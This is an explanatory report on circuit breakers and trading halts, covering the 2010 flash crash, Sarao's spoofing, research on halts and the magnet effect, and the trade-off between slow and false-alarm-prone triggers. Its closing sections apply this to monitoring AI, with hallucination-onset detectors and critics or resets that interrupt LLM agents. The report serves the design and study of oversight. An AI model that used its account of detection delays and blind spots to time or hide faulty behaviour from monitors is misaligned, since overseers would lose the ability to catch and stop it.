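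The 5 percent figure understates the program's weight because the total includes contracts that fast traders bought and resold within seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues found that longer-term investors sold 33,944 more contracts than they bought between 2:32 and the pause. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period. Without it, longer-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had traded as they did. Other traders' behavior surely depended in part on the program, so the comparison can't prove that it caused the crash, but it makes it hard to believe that the program played only a minor role.

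Kirilenko and colleagues had CFTC records of every regular E-mini trade from May 3 to 6, including the account on each side. They used the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, accounts that bought and sold a lot but held small positions. An intermediary's end-of-day position had to average no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and the limits on how much its position varied during the day were tighter still. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest market makers.

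| | High-frequency traders | Market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of active accounts, May 3–5 | 15 | 189 |
| Share of trading volume, May 3–5 | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Share of trading volume, May 6 | 28.6% | 9.0% |
| Largest combined position | About 4,000 contracts | At most 1,500 contracts |
| Trading pattern during the fall | No significant change | Changed significantly |

The intermediaries could not have stopped the crash by trading as they normally did, because together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while one trader wanted to sell 75,000.

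For the last row, the researchers related each group's purchases in every second to price changes in that second and the 20 before it. High-frequency traders tended to buy when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, and market makers did the opposite in the same second. The researchers tested whether either relationship changed during the 808 seconds between the start of the sell program and the pause. The relationship changed for market makers, but the researchers detected no significant change for high-frequency traders.

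This result doesn't clear high-frequency traders of blame. On the three ordinary days, they made 34 percent of the sales that hit the best buy orders, but 55 percent for the last 100 contracts before the best price dropped. Their habit of selling just before a drop does little harm when there are buy orders for hundreds more contracts at slightly lower prices. When there are almost none, it pushes the price down a long way, much as the unchanged selling programs in section 1 became dangerous once buyers withdrew. The data contain only completed trades, so they can't show whether high-frequency traders canceled buy orders while prices were falling.

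Other researchers dispute how the sell program traded. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary of this work, the data firm Nanex argued that the program never sent an order that would trade at once against a waiting buyer, which would mean it only offered contracts and waited for others to take them. Menkveld and Yueshen, using data on the seller's own trades, found that half of its orders were market orders. They also argued that arbitrage between the E-mini and the S&P 500 ETF may have broken down during the crash. If so, the E-mini lost a large group of buyers, as index futures had in 1987.

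In April 2015 the US authorities added another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, whom the staff had not mentioned in 2010. They charged Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. His program placed large E-mini sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so other traders saw far more selling interest than there was. According to the complaint, these orders totaled up to about $200 million on May 6 and at times made up between 20 and 29 percent of all the sell orders on the book.

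Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. Neither offense required proof that he had caused the crash. His false orders may have made buyers more cautious that afternoon, but he was at most one contributor among several. He used similar methods on many other days without a crash, and according to the complaint he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall.

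### Did the pause end the crash?

The claim that the pause came late is often merged with the claim that it worked once it came. It is easy to argue that the pause came late if the fault was the sell program, because the detection delay was almost 13 and a half minutes and the E-mini had already fallen 9 percent below the previous day's close. The delay was only about half a second if the fault was the final plunge of 12.75 points.

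Stop Logic was not designed to detect the first of these faults. It reacts only to chains of stop orders, and for the E-mini only when a chain would move the price by more than 6 points. Ordinary orders could push prices down much further without triggering it, and they did. Stop Logic was late because of what it measured, so a faster computer would not have helped.

The second claim has support beyond the timing. When trading resumed, the fund company still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and it kept selling as the price rose, so enough buyers must have returned to absorb its orders. The pause gave them a chance to place orders and see other orders arrive before anything traded. The final staff report concludes that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset.

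Nobody knows what would have happened without the pause. The price had just dropped more than 1 percent in half a second because hardly any buy orders were left, so it was likely to look cheap to someone. Many of the mini flash crashes in section 1 reversed within seconds without a halt. Stop Logic fires only during or after unusual price moves, so rebounds would often follow it even if it had no effect. A proper test would compare many pauses with similar drops that almost triggered one. The CFTC and SEC staff noted that the rule had paused the E-mini several times in similar conditions during the 2008 financial crisis, but did not report how prices behaved after each pause.

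Stock prices are stronger evidence against the claim. All 30 companies in the Dow reached their lows after the E-mini had paused, 20 of them at 2:46 or later, including seven at 2:47 or later. Trade reports from the New York exchange ran some seconds late, so the true lows were a little earlier, but that is unlikely to explain delays of one or two minutes. Many of the trades at a cent also took place after the E-mini had started to recover.

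The pause probably helped end the fall in futures, since few buyers were left and buyers soon returned even though selling continued. It did not cover stocks, and it did not end the crash there. Rising futures prices may have helped stocks recover by giving arbitrageurs and market makers a price they could trust, but this came too late for individual shares that had no real buy orders.

### The new rules

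In June 2010, within five weeks of the crash, the SEC approved its first change, a five-minute pause on all exchanges for any S&P 500 stock that moved 10 percent within five minutes. The rule reacted to completed trades, so a mistaken trade could trigger it. Within a week, a few erroneous trades in Washington Post Company shares caused a false halt. The rule soon covered more stocks and many ETFs. LULD, which blocks trades outside its band, began replacing it in 2013.

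CME Group had urged regulators to adopt something like Stop Logic for stocks, end stub quotes and set fixed standards for canceling trades. The new pause for stocks lasted five minutes, compared with five seconds for the E-mini. From December 2010, market makers had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price, generally 8 percent for the stocks that the pause covered. The exchanges also set cancellation thresholds in advance. In an event that affected more than 20 stocks, they would cancel trades at least 30 percent away from the reference price, down from the 60 percent they had used in May.

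The SEC approved the present market-wide thresholds in 2012. They were first triggered in March 2020, when trading halted four times, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

Under the present rule, all stocks would have halted for 15 minutes on May 6 when the S&P 500 fell 7 percent below its previous close, shortly before it reached its low of more than 8 percent down. The halt would have prevented many of the trades at a cent. It would also have kept the market closed until about 3:00, by which time the E-mini had actually regained more than half of what it had lost that day.

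## What halts do to prices before and after they fire

A halt can change prices before it starts, because traders expect it, and after it ends, because they have had time to think and place new orders. Both effects are hard to measure because halts happen only when prices are already moving sharply. Stocks usually swing more after a halt than on an average day, but they would probably have swung more without one too.

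### Finding a fair comparison

Researchers have to estimate what would have happened if trading had continued. They can compare a halt with times when the same stock moved just as far without a halt, or with large moves from the years before a halt rule existed. The first method can mislead if exchange staff halted the stock because they expected more news, since matching price moves by size doesn't account for that expectation. The second can mislead if the market changed between the two periods.

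Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, used the rules of the Tokyo Stock Exchange to get around both problems. If the orders at the morning opening imply a price too far from the previous close, the exchange delays the stock's first trade while more orders come in. The limit is a fixed number of yen for each range of share prices. Suppose it is 30 yen for stocks between 1,000 and 1,500 yen. A stock that closed at 1,000 yen then pauses after a 3 percent move, but one that closed at 1,490 yen pauses after a 2 percent move. This difference is unrelated to the day's news, so it works rather like a lottery that gives some stocks more pauses than others.

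Their data cover the 500 most valuable companies on the exchange from January 2014 to March 2021, with 77,528 pauses at the morning opening. In a simple comparison, stocks that had paused were more volatile over the next 30 minutes than stocks that hadn't. When the researchers used only the differences that came from the yen limits, they found the opposite effect: a pause reduced volatility by about 31 percent.

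### The rush to trade before a halt

The magnet effect is the tendency of prices to move faster toward a halt threshold because traders expect the halt. Suppose a fund has to sell 60,000 shares by the end of the day and plans to sell 20,000 an hour. The market is down 6 percent, and a 7 percent fall would stop trading. A halt might prevent the fund from selling later, so it sells all 60,000 shares at once. If several funds do this, the price may reach the threshold even though there is no fresh news and nobody wants to sell more shares than before.

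Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) uses a model to show that bringing trades forward like this can make prices swing more. In a version with two linked markets and a halt that covers both, some traders move from the main market to the smaller one. Price swings and liquidity then fall in the main market and rise in the smaller one.

Borrowing gives traders another reason to sell early. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled an optimist and a pessimist who trade one stock that represents the whole market. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to hold more of the stock. While the market is open, the optimist can sell a little after each piece of bad news and so always repay the loan. If the market closes, the optimist's stock could fall in value below the loan before the optimist can sell. The optimist therefore has to repay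 the loan before trading stops, and the price must fall until the pessimist is willing to keep all of their own wealth in the stock. The price then reflects only the pessimist's opinion, however little of the market's wealth they own.

The optimist starts to sell before the price gets that far. Each piece of bad news then lowers the price both because the stock is worth less and because the halt is closer. In the main example, the threshold is 5 percent below the opening price and the stock's underlying value has a volatility of 3 percent a day. When the price is at the threshold early in the day, the price's volatility reaches 6 percent, about twice what it would be without a circuit breaker. Late in the day it reaches only 4.5 percent, since the market would be closed for less time.

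This is why too tight a threshold can backfire. Ordinary news often brings the price near it, and the early selling then makes a halt even more likely. If an exchange predicts how often the rule will fire by counting how often the market fell 5 percent before the rule existed, its estimate will be too low. Hui Chen, one of the model's designers, recommends wider thresholds in markets with larger ordinary swings, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

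The size of the effect depends on strong assumptions. In the model, the market stays closed for the rest of the day, while a US halt at 7 percent lasts 15 minutes. The stock can lose almost all its value during the closure, so no loan is safe. When the researchers limited the possible loss, the optimist could keep some debt through the halt. The circuit breaker still raised volatility if the optimist owned 30 or 60 percent of all wealth. At 90 percent, the share in the main example, it reduced volatility and raised prices.

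The model also starts from a market that works perfectly, so it leaves out the panic that halts are meant to stop. Even so, in the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found that a circuit breaker can make investors better off overall when much of the trading is irrational speculation, though it does harm when they trade mainly to share risk.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models a panic among investors who may suddenly need cash later and know that the price will be poor if everyone sells at once. Some therefore sell now as a precaution, like depositors in a bank run. If they turn out not to need the cash, these sales were wasteful. The ideal halt would stop only the precautionary sales, but a regulator may be unable to distinguish them from sales by people who need the money today.

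The best threshold therefore depends on when a shortage of cash is likely. If many investors probably need cash now, the threshold should be loose so that they can sell. If a later shortage is fairly likely, a tight threshold prevents a lot of wasteful early selling. If a later shortage is unlikely but still possible, though, a tight threshold causes more of this selling. It limits how far the price can drop, and therefore how much an early seller can lose, so more people sell just in case.

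*Circuit Breakers and Market Runs* (Draus and Van Achter, 2012), which uses an earlier version of the model, shows how a halt can come at the wrong time. When investors expect small losses, few sell early, too few to trigger a halt. If the shortage then arrives, they all try to sell at once, and the halt stops them just when they need the cash. Investors who foresee this have more reason to sell early than they would without the circuit breaker.

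In a laboratory market with the same kind of fear, participants received news over time about whether a shortage was coming. Magnani and Munro, in *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, found that halts could have perverse effects on trading when the news was unreliable, but could leave participants better off when it was reliable, since they then had more to gain from time to think.

Evidence for the magnet effect in real markets is mixed. Chen and his coauthors examined trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared a halt threshold, trading volume rose, sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. This matches their model, but falling markets are usually more volatile anyway, and the S&P 500 has come close to a 7 percent fall on very few days. Kodres reports in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that older tests on futures price limits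 gave conflicting results. Kasahara and Yamada found no magnet effect at the Tokyo opening.

### Prices after trading resumes

*Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) is the best-known early study of what happens after a halt. It covers a period when a person, not a formula, decided when to halt a stock. The study compared halts with "pseudohalts," periods of continued trading that each matched a real halt in time of day, length and the size of the stock's move relative to the market.

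On the first full trading day after a real halt, volume was 230 percent higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was between 50 and 115 percent higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, but the extra volume lasted into the third day. Media coverage explained part of the difference, but a separate effect of the halt remained. Still, staff may have halted the stocks whose news was hardest to interpret, a difference that price moves of the same size would not reveal.

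Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, collected all 1,513 automatic five-minute pauses on Nasdaq from June 2010 to June 2014 and kept the 195 that had enough trading around them to measure. They matched these with 1,755 moves of more than 5 percent within five minutes in the same stocks between January 2009 and May 2010, before the pause rule existed. They then compared how trading conditions changed over two hours in each group, a method called difference-in-differences.

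After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as after a matched price move without one, and it stayed higher for about 30 minutes. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best prices to buy and sell, was about 20 percent wider for the next hour. As the magnet effect would predict, volatility was already higher during the half hour before the pause, and spreads were about 10 percent wider about 45 minutes before it. Yet traders also offered about 25 percent more shares near the best prices, perhaps because the prospect of a pause made them feel safer. The published version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019), also concludes that pauses cause extra volatility and do not cool the market.

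The three studies compare as follows:

| | Lee and colleagues | Hautsch and Horvath | Kasahara and Yamada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of halt | New York halts started by a person | Automatic five-minute pauses on Nasdaq | Automatic pauses at the Tokyo opening, typically about three minutes |
| Compared with | Similar moves without a halt | Large moves before the rule existed | Stocks whose yen limit was further away in percentage terms |
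| Volatility afterward | 50–115% higher on the first day | About twice as high for 30 minutes | About 31% lower for 30 minutes |
| Trading volume | 230% higher on the first day | About twice as high | No clear change |

The Nasdaq and Tokyo results concern different events, so they needn't conflict. A Tokyo pause typically follows a move of 1.5 to 3 percent and prolongs an auction already under way, while a Nasdaq pause follows a much larger move and interrupts ordinary trading. The Tokyo result also applies mainly to borderline cases, where a slightly different yen limit would have changed whether the stock paused, so it doesn't show what a pause does after a 10 percent fall.

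In the Nasdaq comparison, only a 10 percent move triggered a pause until 2013, but a move of just over 5 percent was enough to enter the comparison group. Some of the paused stocks had therefore suffered a bigger shock than the stocks they were matched with, which could account for part of the extra volatility. The comparison period also included early 2009, during the financial crisis, although average volatility, spreads and volume did not differ significantly between the two periods.

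Even in Tokyo, pauses reduced volatility by less when they were most needed: after price falls, during large moves in the whole market, and in stocks that had been very volatile the day before. Kasahara and Yamada suggest that traders hesitate to buy when they fear prices will keep falling. The pauses worked best for stocks that normally trade little, where a few extra orders make a large difference.

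### Learning by trading and learning from an auction

One explanation for the turbulence after a halt is that traders learn what a stock is worth by trading it. Suppose a $50 stock gets bad news, and investors' estimates of its new value range from $30 to $45. If someone sells a large block at $42, the more optimistic investors see that the seller accepted that price and lower their estimates. After thousands of trades, the range may have narrowed to a dollar or two. A halt prevents this, so traders still disagree when it ends and do much of their learning in the first minutes or hours after reopening. That would fit the high volume and quickly fading volatility that Lee and his coauthors found.

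The auction that reopens trading after a halt also reveals what traders think. Exchanges usually publish the likely reopening price during the pause, and traders can respond to it. Traders can cancel an order at no cost before the auction, so an order is weaker evidence of their views than a trade. But an order is also less risky to place than in continuous trading, because nobody with better information can trade against it immediately.

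Toyota closed at 6,309 yen on March 12, 2020. At 9:00 the next morning, the waiting orders implied an opening price of 5,850 yen, a fall of 7.3 percent. New orders during the pause raised that price, and the stock first traded at 9:09 at 5,926 yen, down 6.1 percent. Across all the Tokyo pauses, about 14 percent of the initial move had reversed by the first trade. Most of the reversal came from new orders against the move, priced aggressively enough to shift the likely opening price.

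Kasahara and Yamada also tested how well these prices predicted the stock's closing price that day. At 9:00, the likely opening prices of paused stocks were worse predictors than the prices of stocks that opened on time. By the first trade there was no detectable difference. Traders seem to have held back their orders until shortly before they expected the stock to open, so the likely opening prices improved as predictors only late in the pause.

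Orders placed during pauses on Nasdaq were more likely than usual to reflect a real intention to trade. Traders eventually canceled about 70 percent of them, compared with more than 80 percent in normal times, and more than half remained when trading resumed. After price rises, the prices implied by these orders held up fairly well. After falls, the implied price recovered during the pause but dropped back once trading resumed, although individual stocks varied widely. In the comparison group, the price shortly after a sharp fall was already close to the level at which it later settled, so prices adjusted quickly without a pause.

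An auction can therefore reveal much of what trading would, but less reliably in a falling market. Halts have a clearer advantage when the missing information has to come from outside the market. On November 22, 2016, a hoax press release claimed that the French construction company Vinci would restate its accounts and had dismissed its finance chief. *Beyond Circuit Breakers*, by Kemler, Nasrallah and Veryzhenko, reports that the shares fell more than 18 percent before trading stopped. More trading would not have exposed the hoax, but a halt gives a company time to deny a false report.

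### Halts and crashes from 2015 to 2025

On August 24, 2015, after steep falls in Chinese stocks, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and ETFs under the LULD rule. Most of the pauses were in ETFs. The S&P 500 was never much more than 5 percent below its previous close, so the market-wide rule did not apply. Yet one large ETF that tracks the index briefly fell 26 percent.

An ETF normally trades close to the value of the stocks it holds because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many of the underlying stocks opened late or paused, so arbitrageurs couldn't work out what an ETF was worth, or sell the stocks to offset their risk if they bought it. Some ETFs also paused while rising again, because the price bands blocked a quick recovery. A halt in one security had removed information people needed to price another. Hautsch and Horvath found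 a milder form of this on Nasdaq, where a paused stock afterward moved less closely with the market and with its own industry.

Some evidence points the other way. Brugler and Linton's *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange* (2014) found that suspensions may not improve trading in the halted stock, but help to stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks in a falling market. That benefit would be smaller for securities as tightly linked as an ETF and its holdings, because the price of one is the main evidence for the value of the other.

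China's experiment with market-wide halts lasted four trading days in January 2016. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese stocks, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first day, the index hit the 5 percent threshold, then hit the 7 percent threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 it hit both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes, including the halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

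This is the strongest case for the magnet effect. When trading resumed after the first halt, everyone knew that a further fall of 2 percentage points would lock them in until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to hurry. The US halt of October 27, 1997 was similar. The Dow took until 2:36 p.m. to fall 350 points, which triggered a 30-minute halt. After trading resumed, it fell another 200 points in just 24 minutes, which closed the market.

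Bongaerts and his coauthors think China's circuit breaker failed because its threshold was so tight that selling early cost investors too little. But investors were also worried about the Chinese economy, and stocks fell further that month after the rule was removed. The rule probably sped up the falls of January 4 and 7, but it wasn't their only cause. Traders also had little to learn during the 15-minute halts that would have changed their minds.

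The US thresholds are further apart. After a halt at 7 percent, the market has to fall another 6 percentage points before it halts again, and it did not do so on any day in March 2020. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* gives the dates of the four halts as March 9, 12, 16 and 18. Kodres quotes an article written for the New York exchange by Nicholas Brady, whose Task Force originally proposed circuit breakers, and others. It reported that on three of these days the market stayed near the 7 percent level for most of the rest of the day, while on March 16 it later fell almost twice as far. That description is a little generous, since the S&P 500 ended March 12 down 9.5 percent.

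Experts drew different conclusions from those four days. Kodres thought the halts had slowed the decline, but saw signs of a magnet effect in how prices accelerated toward the threshold. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and suggested that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver judged that the halts had worked well, but wanted coordinated rules for the hours before the market opens too.

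*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a comparison group to study the same four halts. Volatility and bid-ask spreads rose immediately after trading resumed, much as they had after the Nasdaq pauses. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped stabilize the market. This is reasonable if a halt is meant to bring in buyers, but the halts did not make prices smoother in the first minutes after trading resumed.

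After President Trump announced broad new tariffs in April 2025, the S&P 500 fell 4.8 percent on April 3 and 6.0 percent on April 4. The two-day fall was more than 10 percent, but trading never halted because neither day's fall reached 7 percent. The index closed on April 4 about one percentage point short of that threshold. This is weak evidence against a magnet effect, in which prices are drawn toward a halt threshold as they approach it, partly because the 7 percent halt does not apply near the close.

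Crypto exchanges had no common halt when prices collapsed on October 10, 2025, after Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had made large bets on rising prices with little money of their own. When such a trader's collateral runs low, the exchange's software closes the position by selling it, which is called a liquidation. The sale pushes the price down and can exhaust the next trader's collateral, the same kind of loop as the automatic selling in section 1. Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions within a day.

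Prices recovered part of their losses within hours, so the loop ended without a halt, but the recovery came too late for traders who had already lost their positions. In the model with the optimist and the pessimist, borrowers choose to sell because they fear being locked in, whereas many of the borrowers here were forced to sell. A halt could have given them time to add collateral.

A halt would have had to cover all the large exchanges. On Binance, the biggest of them, a token called USDe that is meant to trade near $1 fell to about 65 cents, while it stayed close to $1 elsewhere. A pause on Binance alone might have let traders correct that price. But bitcoin was falling everywhere, so pausing it only on Binance would have trapped customers there while prices moved on other exchanges.

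### Agreement and conflict by type of halt

The effect of a pause lasting only seconds depends heavily on why the price moved. The pause of May 6, 2010 interrupted a plunge in E-mini futures that no fresh news could explain. But pauses in the same contract can also start right after the release of economic data, when the price ought to move. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, compared price changes around such pauses with the changes that other observable factors implied. The futures systematically missed the implied price, mostly by overshooting it. The pause also delays the price's response to the news. A simple price trigger fires in both situations, but a pause is much more likely to help when no news explains the move.

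Studies of single-stock pauses agree that traders use the time to place orders against the price move, but differ on whether trading is calmer afterward. Kasahara and Yamada leave open whether their result differs from the Nasdaq one because of the method or the design of the pauses. To find out, researchers would have to apply the same method to large moves in the middle of the day.

The mix of traders may also affect how prices move before and after a halt. Kemler and his coauthors studied 125 pauses in French stocks on Euronext Paris in 2016. They found that slower traders contributed most to the price moves that led to pauses, especially when prices fell, and that high-frequency traders tended to steady prices after trading resumed. This suggests that a rule aimed only at the fastest programs would miss much of the selling that sets off these pauses.

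Most of the evidence on market-wide halts suggests that prices swing more near the threshold and just after trading reopens. Whether halts leave investors better off is still disputed, and there have been too few to settle the question. The US rule has stopped trading on only five days since 1988. South Korea's halts in 2026 provide more than twice as many cases, which could be compared with days when KOSPI fell almost 8 percent but kept trading.

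## Why triggers fire late, and what firing early costs

A trigger that measures damage can't fire until some damage has occurred. The damage then keeps growing while the monitoring software reports it, a person or program decides that the reading isn't noise, and the stop reaches the faulty system. This delay is the main reason to think that circuit breakers act too late, and it occurs even with a sensible rule and competent staff. The 2010 pause came more than 13 minutes after the sell program started. A price band that follows a moving average adds its own lag.

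### How much harm a delay adds

Suppose harm grows at a constant rate *g* per second, so that after *t* seconds it is exp(*g·t*) times as large, where exp(*x*) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. (In section 1, *g* was instead the ratio of one fall to the one before it.) If the trigger level is θ and the system stops *d* seconds after harm crosses it, the harm at the stop is θ·exp(*g·d*).

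For example, a faulty trading program might have losses that double every 30 seconds (*g* is about 0.023) and a trigger level of $1 million. The monitoring software takes 30 seconds to report the loss, staff take 60 to confirm it, and the stop takes another 30 to reach every exchange. The loss doubles four times in those two minutes, so it reaches $16 million before the program stops.

To keep the final loss to $1 million, the firm would have to set the threshold at $62,500, which losses might reach in an ordinary bad minute. If it keeps the threshold at $1 million and halves the delay to one minute, the final loss is $4 million. But if losses double every 15 seconds rather than every 30, they reach $256 million with the same threshold and the original two-minute delay.

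Exponential growth can't last, and some faults do harm at a steady rate instead. For those faults, each second of delay adds the same amount of harm. The argument is most worrying for feedback loops.

### What a more sensitive trigger costs

A breaker can fire earlier if it triggers on fainter signs of trouble, but those signs also appear when nothing is wrong. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1920s, when factories wanted to know as soon as a machine began making bad parts. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes the two classic methods. Shewhart's method raises an alarm when the latest reading falls outside fixed limits, much like most of the market rules in section 2. Page's cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence from many readings.

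Suppose a trading agent normally sends 100 orders a second, with a standard deviation of 20, and a fault raises the average to 109. Each second, CUSUM divides the likelihood of the latest reading with the fault by its likelihood without the fault, and adds the logarithm of the result to a running total. If the readings follow a normal distribution, a reading of 120 adds 0.35 and a reading of 90 subtracts 0.33, but the total never goes below zero. The trigger fires when the total passes an alarm level *h*.

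While the agent is healthy, the total tends to fall by 0.1 a second, so it keeps returning to zero. During the fault it tends to rise by 0.1 a second. That average rise is *D*, the information that the signal provides per second. Two approximations follow:

- The mean time between false halts is at least about exp(*h*) seconds.
- The detection delay is about *h*/*D* seconds.

A designer who accepts one false halt per million seconds (about 12 days) needs *h* = ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. With *D* = 0.1, the delay is 138 seconds. Making false halts ten times rarer adds ln(10), or 2.3, to *h* and 23 seconds to the delay. The last column below shows how much the harm grows from the start of the fault if it doubles every 30 seconds.

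| Mean time between false halts | Alarm level *h* | Detection delay | Growth of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | 9.2 | 92 seconds | 8 times |
| 100,000 seconds (28 hours) | 11.5 | 115 seconds | 14 times |
| 1 million seconds (12 days) | 13.8 | 138 seconds | 24 times |
| 10 million seconds (4 months) | 16.1 | 161 seconds | 41 times |
| 100 million seconds (3 years) | 18.4 | 184 seconds | 71 times |

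Halme and Koivunen cite proofs that, when false alarms are rare, no detection method using the same signal has a worst-case delay much shorter than CUSUM's. Shewhart's method can be much slower. For the same rate of false halts, it could halt only on readings of at least 195 orders, and it would take about 33 hours on average to detect this fault.

A better signal helps much more than a lower alarm level. If the fault raised the average to 140 orders a second, *D* would be 2 and the delay about 7 seconds. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also notes that the delay is large for faint changes. In the combined formula, harm grows by a factor of the mean time between false halts raised to the power *g*/*D*, which compares how fast the harm grows with how fast the evidence arrives.

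The trade-off gets worse with more agents. If a firm puts this trigger on each of 1,000 agents, it will freeze a healthy one about every 17 minutes. To get back to one false freeze per million seconds across the group, the firm has to limit each trigger to one false freeze per billion seconds, which raises the delay to 207 seconds.

Halme and Koivunen also describe Poor's version of CUSUM, which is meant for cases where the harm from delay grows exponentially. It adds a constant to the total at every reading. For harm that doubles every 30 seconds, the constant would be 0.023. This makes very long delays, which do the most harm, less likely. But it also pushes the total up while the agent is healthy, so the designer has to raise *h* to keep false halts from becoming more frequent.

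These calculations assume that the designer knows what normal and faulty readings look like, but real signals are less clear-cut. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied the same theory to detecting when a language model starts to make things up. Itkin tested this on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained invented material. The study measured time in tokens, the pieces of words that a model writes one after another, and allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens, or about one per text.

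In theory, a detector could flag an invented passage 1.3 tokens after it starts. The fastest detectors caught fewer than a third of these passages and took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the ones they caught. With the misses included, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. An invented passage lasts about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often came after the passage had ended.

### When early intervention spoils good work

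The false alarms discussed so far caused unnecessary stops, but with LLM agents a false alarm can also make a task fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) gave three agents a *critic*, a small language model that read their steps and estimated the probability that a run would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94 percent of the time.

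The critic triggered an intervention when its estimate passed 60 percent. One kind undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other left the action in place but added a warning to reconsider. The researchers tried each kind with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, making four versions. An agent had 15 actions per task and could receive at most three interventions.

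The tests used 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several documents; 30 GAIA tasks, which require web searches and other tools; and 202 ALFWorld chores in a simulated household.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success rate alone | Success rate with intervention, across the four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
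| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that were about to succeed. In one run, the question was which star of the TV series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer immediately, but an intervention made it start a search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3 percent to 46 percent.

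A critic can rank runs well and still interrupt too many good ones. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own, yet 78 runs received three or more interventions, so at least 36 of those runs were on questions it could answer alone. The interventions fixed 7 runs that would have failed and caused 11 to fail that would have succeeded.

Intervention changes the success rate by *p·r* − (1 − *p*)·*q*, where *p* is the share of runs that would fail without it, *r* is the share of those that it rescues, and *q* is the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The change is positive only if *p* is greater than *q*/(*r* + *q*). In the set of 100 questions, *r* was 7/42, or 17 percent, and *q* was 11/58, or 19 percent. Intervention would therefore have helped only if the agent failed more than 53 percent of the time without it, and the agent failed 42 percent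 of the time.

ALFWorld was hard enough to pass this test. A pilot with 50 chores put *r* at about 12 percent and *q* at about 56 percent, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82 percent of the time. Qwen failed about 89 percent of the time. In the full experiment, the best version raised Qwen's success rate by 2.8 percentage points, a small gain that was probably not due to chance.

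Better prediction would not have helped much. When the researchers interrupted Qwen at random on HotPotQA, as often as the critic did, it got 49 percent right. It got 51 percent right with the critic in the same comparison, and 57 percent with no interruptions. Even a perfect critic that interrupted only runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 percentage points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 7 to 11.

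Waiting before the first intervention helps when most runs succeed. A rule that allowed interventions only after the fifth step brought Qwen back to 53 percent on HotPotQA. But in ALFWorld, intervening late eliminated the gain. An agent that usually fails may need help early, although differences of a few points in ALFWorld could be noise.

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) reports much better results. In its main experiment, two agents play a detective game. One has a description of the culprit, and the other has descriptions of ten suspects. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone, which ends the game.

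A monitor measured how uncertain the model was when it named a suspect, based on the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 210 games to estimate the chance of success from this uncertainty and the number of turns so far. If the estimate was too low, the software erased the conversation and restarted the game.

With one reset allowed, the success rate rose by 6.1 percentage points for agents using GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 10.3 for Qwen-2.5-72B. In a version where all agents had the same role, the gains were 4.1 to 7.0 points. But games in the main version took 1.6 times as many turns with one reset and 1.9 times as many with two.

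The researchers also tried a fishing simulation in which agents share a stock of fish and can't undo a catch. The software erased only the latest discussion, before the next catch. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the stock survived in 55 percent of games, up from 35 percent. With only 20 games, each figure is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

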